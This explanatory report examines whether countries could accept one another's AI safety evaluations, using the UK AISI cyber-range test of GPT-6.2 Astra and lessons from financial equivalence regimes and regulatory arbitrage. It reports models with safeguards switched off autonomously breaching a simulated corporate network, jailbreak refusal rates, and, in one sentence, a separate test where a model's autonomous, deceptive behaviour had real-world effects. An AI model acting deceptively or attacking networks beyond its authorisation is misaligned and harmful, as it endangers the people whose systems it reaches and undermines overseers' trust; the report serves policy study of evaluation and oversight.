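# Mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations and the risk of a race downward

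## What it means to accept another country's safety test

Mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations means that countries accept one another's tests of advanced AI models instead of each repeating them. An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The home country is the one whose authority ran the test or supervises the firm, and the host country must decide whether to rely on that work. Financial regulators have used arrangements like this for decades, so much of the evidence on how they work and fail comes from finance. The main worry is a race downward, in which authorities competing for firms or activity lower their standards one after another.

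### A British result and a foreign reader

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a practice network that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find one.

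*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test, drawing on AISI's technical report. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a single attacking machine with a network connection and no login credentials. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account that controls the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

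The conditions matter as much as the score. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking through the outer machines.

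Suppose a second government now has to decide whether businesses on its territory may use GPT-6.2 Astra. It would first need to know which model AISI tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, so the score of 12 out of 12 is a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer could do with the product. It is a much better guide for a government worried about someone stealing the model and removing the safeguards.

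The host would also want to know how closely its own companies resemble Zero Energy, which is small and has no cloud systems or real users. It would also ask how many of the 12 runs would have succeeded without the router mistake, which nobody yet knows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that in the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

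Failures are harder to interpret than successes. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting, and it describes its results in general as a floor rather than a ceiling. A success proves that a model can do at least this much under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. This matters for recognition because a host that wrongly believes a model is dangerous spends money on defence and delays a useful product, while a host that trusts a mistaken clean result lets a dangerous model in.

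How much the host needs to know depends on what it plans to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of the range, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their risks. Another country's cyber agency could give the same advice knowing only the result. The host would need to know much more to ban a model or allow its sale.

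### Kinds of evaluation and who runs them

Zero Energy is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the best out of it. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools and time. AISI has said that it turns safeguards off to find a model's maximum capability. Irregular, a private security firm, ran another capability test, this time with OpenAI's cooperation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

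A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections hold when somebody tries to get round them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's refusal rate is compatible with its having broken into Zero Energy in every completed run, but a host that received only one of these two results would misjudge the product.

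Propensity evaluations measure how a model tends to behave when nobody is asking it to misbehave, such as whether it oversteps its instructions or deceives its users. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model helps a person, usually by giving the model to one group, withholding it from another, and comparing how well they do at the same task. AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy. Its result is evidence about an AI working alone, so a police force would need other evidence to know how much the model would help a mediocre criminal.

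This case involves all three kinds of evaluator. Developers have the fullest access to their own models and an obvious interest in the outcome. Private firms such as Irregular are more independent, but they still need the developer to give them access. The third kind is government institutes. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up an AI safety institute or a similar body. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Korea and Singapore recently ran a joint test of whether AI agents leak data.

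### Steps of reliance

A country can lean on a foreign test lightly or heavily. From the weakest step to the strongest:

1. Sharing information. The host receives a result and promises nothing. In 2024 the members of an international network of institutes agreed to exchange results of their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", as Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recounts.
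2. Using foreign results as evidence. The host weighs the result with whatever else it knows and makes its own decision. An energy regulator abroad might cite Zero Energy when it orders power companies to tighten their networks.
3. Equivalence. The host finds, one-sidedly, that a foreign regime achieves the same results as its own. The European Commission makes such findings about foreign rules for clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyer and seller and bear the loss if one defaults, and this opens the way for EU banks to use clearing houses there. (The next section explains the legal machinery.)
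4. Mutual recognition. Each side accepts the other's tests, approvals or supervision. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories.
5. Harmonisation. Countries make the rules themselves the same. The EU's AI Act is one rulebook for 27 member states.

The largest step is probably from treating a foreign test as evidence to declaring the foreign testing regime equivalent. A regulator that treats Zero Energy as evidence can still discount it for the router mistake, or ignore it. It gives up that case-by-case judgement if it declares the British regime equivalent, at least until it revokes the declaration. Mutual recognition is more awkward to leave because the partner expects something in return. Harmonisation is a slightly odd fit at the top of the list. It binds countries most tightly in what they demand of firms, but two countries with identical rules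 may still refuse to accept each other's tests.

The AI policy paper *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scale for relations between AISI and the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its four levels are separation, communication, coordination and collaboration, and it places "mutually recognise evaluation results" under collaboration, the closest level. For uncertain methods, it instead suggests that both institutions interpret the same evaluation separately and learn from the comparison. Zero Energy looks like a good candidate for this approach, since it is a cyber range being used for the first time and many questions about it remain open.

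### Four things a host can recognise

A host country that "accepts the British test" might be accepting a single result, an evaluator, a rulebook or a supervisor, and these are separate decisions.

If the host accepts only the result, it believes that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, captured this network 12 times out of 12. It can reach that belief by reading the technical report closely, without committing itself to any view of AISI's next report.

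A host country that recognises AISI as an evaluator agrees to trust its future reports, including ones the host cannot check. The host therefore needs evidence about AISI's staff, methods, independence and the security of its testing. Security is a current concern because AISI has disclosed a separate cyber test, with internet access switched on, in which a model's autonomous and deceptive behaviour had real-world effects. A host could reasonably accept every number from Zero Energy and still want to inspect AISI's precautions before relying on it routinely.

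A rulebook sets out what firms must test and what follows from a given result. The rule closest to this case comes from a company, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" cyber threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI judged that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, and Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second criterion. A host can agree with AISI about all of this and still think that OpenAI has set the threshold in the wrong place, or that a company should not be setting it.

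AISI is not a supervisor, which watches a firm over time and can make it change course. Thurnherr and colleagues compared AISI with the EU's AI Office in March 2025. They found that AISI evaluated models but neither oversaw the application of rules nor investigated breaches, while the AI Office was responsible for both but had not yet run a technical evaluation. In finance, the authority that examines a bank usually also supervises it, so a host that trusts the examination can contact the bank's supervisor when something goes wrong. But OpenAI is an American company, so a host could trust the British testers completely and still have no British supervisor of OpenAI to rely on.

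*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 report by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, distinguishes policy interoperability (how well rulebooks align) from institutional interoperability (how well the work of institutions aligns). The latter can go as far as mutual recognition of each other's functions. Governments that negotiate only the text of the rules do not address institutional interoperability.

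### Why countries want recognition, and why they fear it

Accepting another country's safety test saves money, mainly on building the test rather than running it. At a median of $168 a run, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. Building Zero Energy took five months, a specialist security firm and a design review by the NCSC, and a second country that wanted its own version would have to pay for all of that again. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations would also make it cheaper for developers to operate across borders, even where some countries make them compulsory and others leave them voluntary.

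Money is not the only constraint, however. Thurnherr points out that capacity is limited even in the UK and the US, whose institutes also have more direct access to the leading developers. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI supplied it in that form. Most governments have no comparable relationship with the company, and a developer might well be unwilling to give thirty governments the access it now gives one or two.

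Speed may be the strongest reason to accept another country's test. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a significantly harder range every time. If a host starts building its own range after reading the December report and works at AISI's pace, it will finish in May 2027, when these models may already have been replaced.

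Recognition helps with speed only if results arrive in time. AISI published its findings two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. A host that wanted to decide before the launch would have needed them privately in November. Thurnherr would keep this kind of information out of the network by default, though sharing it with one trusted ally might still make sense. Leaked results could help a developer's competitors or point an attacker towards a promising technique, and detailed elicitation methods partly explain how to get a model to do dangerous work. Developers who learned that their secrets had been shared abroad might also stop cooperating with the institute at home.

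Another objection is scientific. Thurnherr warns of a research monoculture in which every country depends on the same methods. AISI caught its router mistake and published it. If it had not, every government that relied on Zero Energy would have inherited the error, with no test of its own to compare against. Countries also differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so a host that accepts another country's verdict may also be accepting that country's risk tolerance.

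People cite the fear of a race downward both for and against shared standards. Thurnherr argues that shared standards make a race less likely because they leave fewer "regulatory havens" where developers could move to take advantage of weak rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Howell and Ifayemi worry that countries seeking agreement will settle on the lowest common denominator. Both could be right, because agreement removes havens only if the shared standard is high. If it is low, developers will find weak rules everywhere.

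Recognition seems most dangerous when countries have no agreed testing standard. Suppose ten countries accept each other's results, and one has an institute that makes little effort to draw out what a model can do and so tends to find little. A developer could take its model to that institute, without moving its staff or headquarters, and use the clean report in the other nine markets. The stricter institutes would then lose business. But refusing recognition can also do harm, because some of those nine countries would test badly or not at all on their own. Which does more harm depends on how carefully a country checks another's testing regime before accepting its results, and on whether it keeps checking afterwards.

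## How financial regulators decide that foreign rules are good enough

By July 2019 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had made more than 280 equivalence decisions about the financial rules of over 30 countries, according to its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019).

Clearing houses, or central counterparties (CCPs), are a good example of the procedure because misjudging a foreign CCP's rules could be very expensive. To protect itself against a default, a CCP collects collateral, called margin, from the banks that deal with it directly (its clearing members) and makes them pay into a shared default fund. If a large foreign CCP collected too little and failed, European banks could lose money because of another country's poor supervision.

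### The EU procedure, step by step

Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012* (2012), usually called EMIR, sets out the procedure for recognising foreign central counterparties (CCPs). The Commission first decides whether a country's regime is equivalent to the EU's. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, then decides whether to recognise each CCP that applies from that country. A foreign CCP needs both approvals before it can serve clearing members or trading venues in the EU.

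To be found equivalent, the country must hold its CCPs to legally binding requirements equivalent to the EU's, and its authorities must supervise them and enforce the rules effectively. The country must also have its own effective system for recognising foreign CCPs. Under a 2024 amendment, the Commission can waive this reciprocity condition where that would be proportionate, for instance because the country's CCPs are small or do little business with the EU.

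The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can give the European Commission technical advice comparing foreign rules with the EU's. Its September 2013 advice on central counterparties (CCPs) under the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) listed a number of differences. The European Commission took until March 2016 to adopt *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377*, which found the US regime equivalent on certain conditions.

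The British case needed much less analysis, because the UK had copied EMIR into its own law when it left the EU and the Bank of England kept supervising the same CCPs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) assesses British rules and supervision in two short paragraphs. Reciprocity was harder to establish, because the UK had suspended parts of its recognition system and given the Bank of England wide powers to withdraw temporary recognition from foreign CCPs. The Commission complained of legal uncertainty but accepted that the UK met the condition for now. The decision covers only CCPs that already had British authorisation at the end of 2020, and it expires on 30 June 2028.

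ESMA needs a cooperation arrangement with the home supervisor before it can recognise a foreign CCP. The arrangement must give ESMA access to any information it requests about the CCPs. For the UK, this information includes margin levels, stress tests and the size of default funds. The home supervisor must also promptly tell ESMA when it thinks a CCP has broken the conditions of its authorisation, and must agree to ESMA's investigations and on-site inspections.

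This step can delay recognition, as it did for the Clearing Corporation of India, the country's main bond clearing house. The firm had lost its EU recognition, and *ESMA recognises CCIL as third-country CCP* (Srinivasan, 2026) traces the standoff to ESMA's wish to oversee the firm directly. In January 2026, after two years of talks, ESMA signed a memorandum with the Reserve Bank of India that let the firm apply again, and ESMA recognised it from 30 June 2026. In September, ESMA signed a memorandum with India's securities regulator, which it described as a further step towards restoring access to Indian CCPs.

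Once a CCP applies, ESMA has 30 working days to check that the application is complete and then 180 working days to decide. It looks at how the firm is authorised and supervised at home, and it must refuse a firm from a country on the EU's list of serious money-laundering risks. It reviews every recognition at least once every five years. Between reviews, it monitors changes in the foreign rules and sends the Commission a confidential report each year.

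### Sorting firms by the damage they could do

ESMA also decides how far to rely on the home supervisor. It places a CCP in Tier 2 if the firm is, or is likely to become, systemically important to the EU, and otherwise in Tier 1. ESMA considers the firm's size and complexity, the effects of its failure, who its members are, whether other CCPs could take over its work, and how closely it is connected to the rest of the financial system.

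There are also numerical thresholds, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1303* (2020). ESMA can place a CCP in Tier 2 only if at least one of these is true:

- Its open positions in securities and exchange-traded derivatives in EU currencies peaked above €1,000 billion over a year.
- Its outstanding over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives in EU currencies, which are contracts that firms trade privately rather than on an exchange, peaked above €1,000 billion in face value over a year.
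- Margin and default fund contributions from EU clearing members averaged more than €25 billion over two years.
- EU firms would have to pay more than €3 billion if the CCP's two largest members defaulted in extreme but plausible conditions.

Passing a threshold doesn't automatically put a firm in Tier 2. ESMA still has to weigh the wider criteria, although each extra threshold the firm passes makes Tier 2 more likely.

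A Tier 2 CCP must comply with the EU's requirements as well as those at home. It must consent in writing to hand over any document within three working days and to let ESMA into its premises, and an independent lawyer must confirm that this consent is enforceable. The CCP can ask for "comparable compliance", the subject of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1304* (2020), under which ESMA may count compliance with a home rule as compliance with the matching EU rule. This gives the CCP some relief, but ESMA still supervises it alongside its home regulator.

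In January 2025, ESMA's *List of third-country central counterparties recognised to offer services and activities* (2025) had 37 recognised CCPs, of which only two British firms, LCH Limited and ICE Clear Europe, were in Tier 2. If a CCP would pose too much risk even when fully complying with the Tier 2 conditions, ESMA can recommend that the Commission refuse recognition for some of its services. The Commission can then give the market up to two years to adapt, and can extend that period once by six months. ESMA (2021) assessed both British firms in this way, and both kept their recognition. In December 2025, ESMA confirmed LCH's Tier 2 status until June 2028.

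The tiers make equivalence less of an all-or-nothing judgement. The EU can accept that British rules are as good as its own and still refuse to leave the supervision of LCH to British regulators.

### One margin rule, judged two ways

A regulator can check whether a foreign regime has a match for each domestic rule, or whether it gives the same protection by whatever means. The European Commission favours comparing outcomes. Foreign rules need not be identical to EU rules, but they must fully achieve the results EU rules are meant to produce.

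The two methods led to different results in the long dispute over US margin requirements. When a clearing member defaults, the CCP needs time to close out the member's positions, and prices can move against the CCP in the meantime. Regulators therefore set a minimum "liquidation period" for the CCP to assume when it calculates margin. For exchange-traded derivatives such as futures, the EU required two days and the US one.

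In a line-by-line comparison, the US rules fail because they base margin on one day of price moves rather than two. If price moves on different days are independent and typically the same size, the likely move grows with the square root of time, so two-day margin is about √2, or 1.41, times one-day margin. On the same portfolio, the American method would therefore collect about 29% less.

But American CCPs also had to collect customers' margin gross, meaning separately for each customer, while EU rules let a clearing member net its customers' positions against one another first. Suppose one customer bets that gold will rise and another bets the same amount that it will fall, and each position needs $10 million of margin for one day. A CCP would collect $20 million under the American rules but could end up collecting nothing under the EU rules, because the positions cancel out.

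More generally, let G be the total one-day margin when the CCP counts each customer separately, and N the one-day margin on the customers' combined net position. A CCP collects G under the American method and about 1.41 × N under the European method. The American CCP therefore holds more margin whenever N is less than about 71% of G.

The CFTC tested the difference on seven days of real data. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, told Markets Media that the American method produced between 160% and 421% of the European amount for every clearing member on every day. Two other clearing houses showed even larger differences. Massad was defending his own agency's rule, but the differences he reported are large.

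None of this helps with the positions that clearing members hold for themselves. Both systems calculated margin for those positions on a net basis, so nothing made up for the missing day.

| Exchange-traded positions | US rule | EU rule | Line by line | By outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' | One day, gross | Two days, typically net | Not equivalent | Equivalent |
| Clearing members' own | One day, net | Two days, typically net | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |

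Mondaq's *Update on third country equivalence under EMIR* dates the political agreement to 10 February 2016. The European Commission accepted the American rule for customers but attached a condition for members' own positions. To qualify for recognition, an American CCP had to write a two-day period into its internal rules, which become binding once the CFTC approves them. It also had to adopt measures to keep margin from falling too low in calm markets and then jumping in a crisis, and hold enough money in advance to survive the default of its two largest members. ESMA would check each applicant. The EU thus got the protection it wanted without asking the US to change its general rules. The Commission left out certain American agricultural contracts because it thought they posed a negligible risk to the EU.

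The outcome test seems better here, because a line-by-line test would have rejected a customer margin system that usually holds more collateral. But the outcome test's result depends on what customers hold. If a clearing member's customers all make the same bet, there is nothing to net, N equals G, and the American method collects 29% less. Seven days of data can't show how often that happens or whether it happens just before a crash, so a regulator that relies on outcomes has to keep measuring them.

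Comparing outcomes also requires a common measure. Both margin methods produce a sum of money, whereas two AI evaluations of the same danger may produce scores on unrelated scales. Even in finance, a common measure is sometimes missing. EU rules required CCPs to hold enough liquid resources (cash and assets they can quickly turn into cash) to cover the default of their two largest members. American rules didn't, but they did require procedures for covering any shortfall. The Commission judged the outcomes equivalent but offered no figures to support this.

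### Substituted compliance in the United States

American regulators usually register the foreign firm themselves. The CFTC explained in a notice connected with the 2016 EU decision that a foreign CCP must in certain circumstances register with it and then comply with the relevant US requirements. Under substituted compliance, a registered CCP can meet a US requirement by following its home country's rule if the CFTC finds the two comparable. The CFTC also needs a memorandum of understanding with the home supervisor.

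The CFTC can therefore accept a country's rules on governance, for example, while insisting on its own rules for customers' money. The foreign CCP avoids some duplicate rules but can still lose its American registration. A Tier 1 firm in the EU gets more relief, since it mostly answers to its home supervisor. The European Commission nevertheless accepted the American system as effectively equivalent to its own when it applied the reciprocity condition.

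The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has a similar power over foreign dealers in security-based swaps. These are derivatives tied to a single security, a loan or a narrow index. Under its Rule 3a71-6, the SEC can let a dealer meet certain American requirements by following comparable foreign ones, though the dealer remains subject to American anti-fraud law. Since 2020 the SEC has issued orders allowing this for dealers from Germany, France and the UK, among others.

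### The 2008 arrangement between the SEC and Australia

The SEC had already tried something more ambitious. Bright Law's *Australia-USA securities and financial services mutual recognition* recounts that in 2008 the SEC and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) agreed to formally assess how far each other's systems gave investors comparable protection. On 25 August that year they signed what the SEC (2008) called a mutual recognition arrangement.

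The arrangement offered less than its name suggests. The two sides recognised each other's systems "for purposes of considering exemptive relief" (ASIC, 2008), so an exchange or broker-dealer would still have to apply to the other country's regulator for an exemption from its rules. According to Mondaq (2008), an Australian broker-dealer could ask to deal with certain qualified American investors in securities listed on an Australian market. If it succeeded, it would become an "Exempted Entity" under a separate supervisory memorandum (ASIC, 2008).

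Each regulator kept the right to pursue fraud under its own law. The SEC would have to publish each proposed exemption for comment and then vote on it. Compliance Week (2008) reported that the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, thought the first exemptions could come as early as January 2009.

There is no sign that either side ever granted one. Lehman Brothers collapsed three weeks after the signing, and Cox left office in January 2009. The crisis probably explains much of the failure, since it was a bad time to ask American regulators to supervise less. The arrangement was also designed in a way that let the SEC abandon it by not acting, because it did not by itself give any firm access.

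### The Berne agreement: recognition by treaty

The Berne Financial Services Agreement between the UK and Switzerland is much closer to true mutual recognition. The two governments signed it on 21 December 2023, and the Swiss Parliament approved it in March 2025 (Skandamis, *The Berne Financial Services Agreement between Switzerland and the United Kingdom*). It entered into force on 1 January 2026 (British government, *The Berne Financial Services Agreement*, 2024). Gerace (2025), in *UK, Swiss firms gear up for first financial services agreement*, describes it as the first legally binding agreement of its kind in the world.

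According to Huertas in *Berne meets Basel via Brussels*, the agreement covers wholesale business, mainly in investment services and insurance. It includes wealthy individuals who are sophisticated investors but excludes ordinary savers. This limits the harm if one country's supervision is weaker than the other believed, because the customers covered are the ones best able to look after themselves.

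The treaty works by deference: the host country accepts the home country's rules and supervision in place of its own. A Swiss investment firm with a wealthy client in London can therefore follow Swiss rules. To qualify, a firm must be authorised at home to provide the service and appear on the relevant register, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms*. Britain implemented its side through an exclusion from its licensing law, as described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 (Mutual Recognition Agreement) (Switzerland) Regulations 2025* (2025).

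The two rulebooks still differ, but each government has accepted that the other's standards are similarly high. The Commission uses the same outcome test, but here both governments have bound themselves to the result.

Suspending a treaty is generally harder than repealing a one-sided decision. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which binds both countries, a government can suspend a bilateral treaty on grounds set out in the treaty, with the other side's consent, or in response to a material breach. If it alleges a breach, it must give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. The Commission can suspend or revoke its decision on British CCPs at any time. The treaty therefore gives firms some security by limiting the host's freedom to react. After only eleven months, the Berne agreement offers little evidence of how the two governments would handle a serious disagreement.

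### Does discretion invite politics?

The main objection to equivalence is that the host can refuse it for reasons unrelated to the quality of the foreign rules. The European Commission calls equivalence a "unilateral and discretionary" act, and a country has no right to a positive decision, or even to an assessment, even if it meets every criterion. The Commission also considers sanctions policy, money laundering, tax cooperation and "other relevant external policy priorities".

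In FIA's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019), the London lawyer Jonathan Herbst of Norton Rose Fulbright warned that the Commission's equivalence process could be political and slow, and that any assessment could change. Another, Chris Bates of Clifford Chance, went further and accused the Commission of believing that it could "weaponise" equivalence. He cited the time limit it had put on recognition of Swiss stock exchanges while it was pressing Switzerland to accept a wider treaty. In *Switzerland and UK normalise stock exchange relations* (2021), the Swiss Bankers Association complained similarly that an EU authority had confirmed the technical equivalence of Swiss exchange rules and only political recognition was missing. These critics all speak for an industry that wants access to the EU market, but the Commission's own policy supports their description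 of its powers.

The Commission replies that equivalence is mainly a way to manage risk. The EU's own market suffers if a foreign regime fails, and no criteria written in advance can anticipate every way this could happen. Discretion lets the Commission ask for stronger assurances from a country whose firms do a lot of business in the EU. It can also grant equivalence for part of a regime, for a limited time or on conditions, as it did with American margin rules. A host that had to accept every regime that met a checklist would lose these options.

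This is a good argument for discretion about risk but a much weaker one for using equivalence as leverage in an unrelated negotiation, and the two uses can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, the Commission granted Britain only three years of equivalence, even though British rules were copies of the EU's. It was reasonably worried about financial stability, because a single British CCP cleared more than 90% of euro-denominated OTC interest rate derivatives. But it also wanted to build up the EU's own clearing industry, and the time limit served both purposes. More transparency would help outsiders judge such decisions. The Commission now generally publishes draft decisions for 30 days of comment, but ESMA's annual monitoring reports remain confidential.

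A host might keep recognising a foreign regime because stopping would be too disruptive. If the concern is a race downward, this mistake matters more than the unfair refusals that critics of discretion mostly worry about. When Britain left the EU, the Commission granted temporary equivalence partly to avoid an abrupt disruption to clearing. A power to revoke recognition at any time is less useful when using it would cut the host's own banks off from a service they need. The EU has since tried to make refusal less disruptive. Under the 2024 amendments, firms with enough of this business must keep active accounts at central counterparties inside the EU and clear a representative share of certain derivatives there.

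## How firms exploit differences between regulators

Recognition lets a firm do business in one country under another country's supervision, so the firm has a reason to care which country supervises it. A firm engages in regulatory arbitrage when it chooses its location, legal form or supervisor to face weaker rules.

### What counts as arbitrage

A choice counts as regulatory arbitrage only if the law offers at least two ways of doing what is economically the same business, and the firm picks one because the rules are lighter or the supervisor is more lenient. A German bank that opens in Warsaw because Poles want mortgages is expanding, not engaging in arbitrage, even if Polish rules are lighter. The test is whether the bank would have opened there under identical rules. This test is hard to apply to a single firm because firms rarely admit to such motives, so most of the evidence comes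 from patterns across many firms.

Regulatory arbitrage is legal. Unlike a bank that hides bad loans from its examiner, a bank engaged in arbitrage changes which rules apply to it and then obeys them. Its regulator has no offence to punish and can only try to close the gap in the rules.

Firms can exploit the same gap between regulators for decades without any authority changing its rules, so arbitrage doesn't necessarily cause a race downward.

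There are three main forms:

- Moving the activity. A bank that faces strict rules at home can do more of its lending through a subsidiary in a country with looser ones.
- Changing the legal form. Before the 2008 crisis, banks set up separate vehicles, outside their own balance sheets, to hold loans and other debts. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, point out that this let banks borrow more against the same capital.
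- Choosing the supervisor. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide became a thrift, a type of savings bank, and so came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis for the reasons: one of Countrywide's previous regulators had begun to look harder at its property appraisals, and another disliked one of its riskier mortgages.

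These forms overlap. For example, a bank that turns a foreign subsidiary into a branch changes only its legal form but usually gets a different supervisor too.

### Bank lending and lighter rules

Houston and colleagues looked for arbitrage in the foreign business of banks from 26 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they calculated how fast the banks of one were increasing their claims (loans, securities and other assets) on residents of the other. They had 120 recipient countries and about 14,000 observations. In simplified form, their model was:

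growth in claims = a × strictness at home + b × strictness in the recipient country + other factors

If banks avoid strict rules, they should move more money out of countries with strict rules and less into them. The measures of strictness came from three worldwide surveys, which asked regulators questions such as whether banks could sell insurance and whether a supervisor could remove a bank's directors. Other factors in the analysis included national income, distance, a common language and the strength of legal institutions.

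As expected, foreign claims grew about 1.05 percentage points a year faster when capital rules in the home country were one standard deviation stricter, and 0.77 points slower when the recipient country's rules were stricter by the same amount. For the power of bank supervisors, the corresponding differences were 1.29 points faster and 1.15 points slower. These differences are sizeable, because claims grew by only 2.9% a year on average.

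But lax rules weren't enough to attract much money. In a related model of total inflows, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with 6 points more growth. Differences in regulation also mattered much more when the recipient country was developed or had strong property rights. Banks apparently want courts that enforce debts as well as light supervision. For a host country deciding whom to recognise, this suggests that a respectable financial centre with one weak area of regulation may be a bigger worry than an obscure haven.

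The study sorted claims by the nationality of the bank, but a loan that a bank makes from its headquarters often stays under home rules even if the borrower is abroad. Some of the money counted as moving therefore didn't avoid the home country's rules. To address this, Houston and colleagues also looked at where 301 large banks had subsidiaries, which must follow local rules. Banks from strict countries were again more likely to have subsidiaries in lax ones.

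It is harder to show that regulatory gaps cause the lending, because a government might tighten or loosen its rules in response to an inflow of foreign money. The study tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect bank regulation but have no direct effect on lending. These included a country's latitude and its ethnic diversity. The results held, but latitude is related to so much else about a country's economy that this isn't very reassuring. The study is good evidence that lending and regulatory gaps go together, but weaker evidence that the gaps cause the lending.

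### British capital rules and foreign branches

A better test of cause comes from Britain, where the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. Capital is the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors do, and the ratio divides it by the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%.

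These minimums covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, while a branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so Britain relied on the home authority to set the branch's capital requirement, usually at 8%. Two banks in London could therefore compete for the same borrower under different capital rules.

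Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches from 1998 to 2007. They found that when the FSA raised a regulated bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the increase cut growth in the bank's lending to non-financial businesses by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

For each branch, they then built a reference group of regulated banks, giving more weight to lending in the industries the branch served. When higher capital requirements reduced the group's lending growth by 1%, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3%.

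This doesn't mean that the branches more than filled the gap, because they were much smaller. The average branch lent £630 million and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion, although there were more branches. The share of the lost lending that the branches replaced was roughly:

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

If higher requirements led regulated banks to lend £9 billion less, foreign branches would lend about £3 billion more. The true offset was probably larger, since this estimate excludes loans from banks abroad and money companies raised by selling bonds or shares. Even so, the FSA's rule seems to have kept most of its effect.

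The causal claim depends on the FSA not having set requirements in response to banks' lending. If it had raised requirements on banks whose borrowers were already in trouble, those banks would have cut lending even without the increase. But the FSA mostly looked at a bank's organisation, systems and reporting when setting requirements, and Aiyar and colleagues found almost no link between changes in a bank's requirement and recent changes in its bad loans.

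It's less clear that all of this was arbitrage. A company that can't get a loan from one bank tries another, and the second bank may lend just because it wants the business. Preliminary research suggests a clearer case of arbitrage in groups that had both a British subsidiary and a British branch. When the FSA raised the subsidiary's requirement, these groups seemed to shift loans to the branch, and the effect was larger than between unrelated banks.

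### The same bank under two supervisors

Two authorities can apply the same rule differently, so differences between rules are only part of the problem. In banking, this is hard to show by comparing the banks under each supervisor. If one supervisor's banks get better ratings, the supervisor might be lenient or the banks might be better. Banks also have some choice of supervisor, so risky banks may gather under a lenient one.

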